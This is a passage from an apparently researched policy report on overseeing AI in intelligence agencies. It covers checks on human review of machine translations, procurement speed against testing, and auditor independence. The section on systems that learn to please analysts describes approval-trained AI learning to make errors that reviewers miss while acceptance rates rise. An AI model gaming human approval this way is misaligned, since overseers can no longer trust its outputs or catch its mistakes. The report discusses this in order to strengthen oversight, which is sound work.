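**A second analyst.** Another analyst re-examines all 50 rejected translations and one in five of the accepted ones (190 of 950), without knowing what the first reviewer decided. If she finds 14 errors among the 190, there are probably about 70 among all 950. This method uses real errors, but she may miss the same ones as the first reviewer. If she recognised all 30 of the errors he rejected but only half of those he accepted, the overseer would estimate that he had let through 54 per cent of errors when the true figure was 70 per cent. She therefore needs something he lacked, such as the original recording, more time or a better command of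 the language.

Internal oversight should examine how long analysts spend reviewing each translation. If a proper check takes two minutes, 1,000 translations need about 33 hours. If the software's logs show that reviewers spent ten hours in total, they can have properly checked at most 300, even if they signed off all 1,000. Long review times are weaker evidence of proper checking, because an analyst may leave a translation open while she makes a telephone call. If managers set a minimum time, some analysts will let it pass without checking properly and then sign off.

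**Reasons for overrides.** Under the workflow described earlier, analysts record why they reject an output. An overseer can compare those reasons with the second analyst's findings. If the recorded reason for 12 of the 20 wrongly rejected translations is "contradicts earlier reporting", the reviewers may be rejecting new information because it does not fit their existing view.

**Error rates after deployment.** Performance can deteriorate while the acceptance rate barely changes. Suppose an update raises the number of wrong translations from 100 to 150, and reviewers behave exactly as before. They will now accept 105 errors instead of 70, but the acceptance rate will fall only from 95 to about 94 per cent. Overseers should repeat the sampling after every significant change and keep separate results for each version. User complaints are also useful, but they include only errors that somebody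 noticed.

When these tests show a high miss rate, the agency can try a remedy and measure again. For example, it could give half of its reviewers, chosen at random, a button that plays the relevant seconds of the recording. If they accept 40 per cent of planted errors while the others accept 70 per cent, the agency has good evidence that the button helps reviewers catch errors. The agency should run the same kind of test before adopting a rule that every reviewer must tick a box marked "checked".

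All five methods work best when an output has a definite right answer, and a draft about a government's intentions usually doesn't have one. An overseer can plant false claims among the supporting facts, but needs another way to examine the judgement itself.

### Systems that learn to please analysts

Acceptance rates do more damage when an agency also uses them to train its systems. *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* (Stray, 2023) explains how this could happen with software that chooses reports for analysts to read. Developers want the software to pick relevant reports, but relevance cannot be measured directly, so they may train it to get more clicks and higher ratings from analysts.

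Software that learns from analysts' clicks favours the kinds of reports they already open. An analyst who suspects a missile test opens reports that support her suspicion. The software shows her more of them, she becomes more certain, and she opens still more. Her clicks can also affect colleagues. People tend to click on items near the top of a list, and if the software treats those clicks as a sign of quality, it will move the same reports up everyone else's list. The whole team may end up reading the same few reports. Because analysts help decide what the agency collects, the bias can also spread to collection, as in the feedback loop that Hughes and colleagues described.

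Despite the word "lie" in the title, the software need not intend to deceive. The translation example shows how training on approval could produce the same effect. If developers treat every accepted translation as a good one, 70 of their 950 good examples are errors that reviewers found convincing. The 30 errors that reviewers caught count as bad examples. The next version may therefore make fewer errors that reviewers notice and more that they miss. It could still get 100 translations in 1,000 wrong, but with reviewers accepting 90 of them instead of 70. The acceptance rate would rise from 95 to 97 per cent, and the agency might report this as an improvement.

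Most of the evidence for this warning comes from outside intelligence work. Many simulations of recommender systems have found that users end up with an increasingly narrow selection of content, but evidence from real platforms is less clear. Stray notes that when experimenters paid people to stop using social media, polarisation rose in some settings and fell in others. No experiment in the article tests an intelligence agency's software. But the mechanism requires only that developers reward approval and that people sometimes approve of bad outputs, and the second condition is well established.

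Letting analysts adjust the settings would help only a little, because few users of such systems do so and people seldom notice their own bias. Stray instead proposes that people regularly rate a sample of the software's output against the analytic standards, using an existing scale for intelligence reports. Developers could also train a second model to predict those ratings and use its predictions to choose reports, much as YouTube and Facebook do with user surveys. The rating would be expensive, it is unclear who would do it, and the raters have biases too. At best, the system would be about as unbiased as a careful analyst.

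If developers train the system on the ratings, they may also teach it to please the raters. An overseer could guard against this by reserving some of the ratings for audits. The overseer could also keep some planted errors out of training, because a system trained on the errors used to test it could pass the test and still miss new ones.

### Buying faster and testing first

In a June 2026 speech published by the CIA, its director, John Ratcliffe, promised "smart risks" and made the case for buying technology faster. Buying a new piece of technology for the whole agency used to take up to 24 months, followed by at least nine months of security assessment. Ratcliffe said the agency now aims to complete most purchases within six months and had made nearly 400 in half a year. He argued that the CIA cannot wait for a risk-free approach because none exists.

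Delay has real drawbacks. An agency that took three years to approve a language model would now be introducing one from 2023. Analysts who lack a good approved tool may also turn to an unapproved one, as someone at West Midlands Police apparently did with Copilot. Even NSM-25 warned that the United States would fall behind if it moved too slowly, so the dispute is about how much checking should come before a tool is used.

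Critics of the new memorandum think it requires too little. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) more neutrally describes a shift in priority from governance to speed. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) takes almost the opposite view, describing the memorandum and an executive order on AI security from the same month as a turn towards caution after the administration had left technology companies relatively unrestricted.

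The text partly supports each reading. The White House tells agencies to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay", but also to test them rigorously. It gives agencies the same 120 days to speed up purchasing and to submit standard testing methods for review. Agencies could therefore speed up purchases before they have an agreed way to test what they are buying.

The main reason to approve a tool before use is that a bad one is much harder to deal with once people depend on it. In the port example, the model owner has to trace every assessment that relied on version 5. Testing before deployment also gives auditors a baseline for judging whether performance has declined. But one test is not enough, because the vendor will update the software and the material it processes will change.

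Testing a tool's accuracy can be quick compared with buying it. Suppose an agency has 200 old documents with translations it knows are correct, and checking the tool's version of each against them takes 15 minutes. The test would take 50 hours, or just over four days for two people each working six hours a day. If the tool got 20 translations wrong, its true error rate would probably be between 7 and 15 per cent. The test would not find rare faults, but it would reveal a plainly unsuitable tool. The delays Ratcliffe described came from purchasing and security assessment, so the CIA could shorten both without skipping a week of accuracy tests.

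The agency could then release the tool for low-risk work, such as deciding which recordings a linguist should hear first, and keep testing it. It should also test the reviewers before approving the tool for work in which a translation might be the only support for a warning to a minister. Ratcliffe's plan to "course correct" depends on such measurements, because an agency that knows only its acceptance rate may not notice when a correction is needed.

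Measuring human review will become more important if people have less to do with each output. Reporting on Ratcliffe's speech, Insurance Journal (2026) noted that official guidelines did not directly state how much human involvement AI tools would need. It also described revised Pentagon principles that would let AI initiate action while people monitor it, whereas people currently take the first step. The principles concern the choice of battle targets, but an intelligence agency could make the same change by letting software issue routine reports unless someone objects. The miss rate would then largely determine how many false reports went out.

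### Independence, access and technical staff

Under ICD 505, each agency audits its own AI, and only the agency's own personnel must be able to verify the results. The chief AI officers also have conflicting duties. They promote the use of AI, receive reports of misuse, and run the process for dealing with inaccurate outputs. An officer whose success depends on adoption has a reason not to look hard for problems. An inspector general, or another office that gains nothing from a good result, should therefore run the tests of human review and choose the samples.

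Besides policies, overseers also need the records required to repeat the tests described above: the original material, the exact outputs, the reviewers' decisions and the logged times, all matched to the right version of the software. ICD 505 lets agencies list especially sensitive models separately, so some may be missing from the central registry, and overseers need access to those separate lists too. Contracts should also give overseers access to the vendor's records. The new memorandum helps with unannounced changes, because the White House wants to prevent companies from materially changing a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

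Such access is easier to arrange before an agency has dozens of tools. Horsley has begun discussing this with New Zealand's agencies and sees an opportunity to build support for independent oversight into their procedures while they are still adopting AI. An inquiry cannot later establish which version produced an output if the agency's software never recorded it.

Expertise may be harder to secure. Computer Weekly reports that IPCO's panel has six technical experts, and asks whether they are able to oversee the intelligence community. The panel advises the judges who approve surveillance but cannot constrain their decisions, according to IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel* page. Britain's parliamentary Intelligence and Security Committee has had wider difficulties. ISC (2025) welcomed the first signs of action on the "long-standing inadequacy" of its governance, resources and remit.

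Overseers who are short of staff may be tempted to use AI. Australia's Inspector-General reported that the office did not use AI in its oversight work but had started exploring possible uses (IGIS, 2026). Jessup found that some of the agencies already used AI to monitor and audit their models. This can help with large volumes of material, but a model that audits a similar model may miss mistakes that both tend to make. People should therefore re-examine a random sample of what the auditing model passes.

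An overseer can begin with a small team. For the translation tool, this could be two linguists, an engineer who can extract the logs and a statistician who can design the sample. Re-examining 190 accepted and 50 rejected translations at 15 minutes each would take the linguists 60 hours between them, or five working days if they split the work evenly and each did six hours a day. The same team could test a different tool each month, starting with those whose mistakes would do the most harm.
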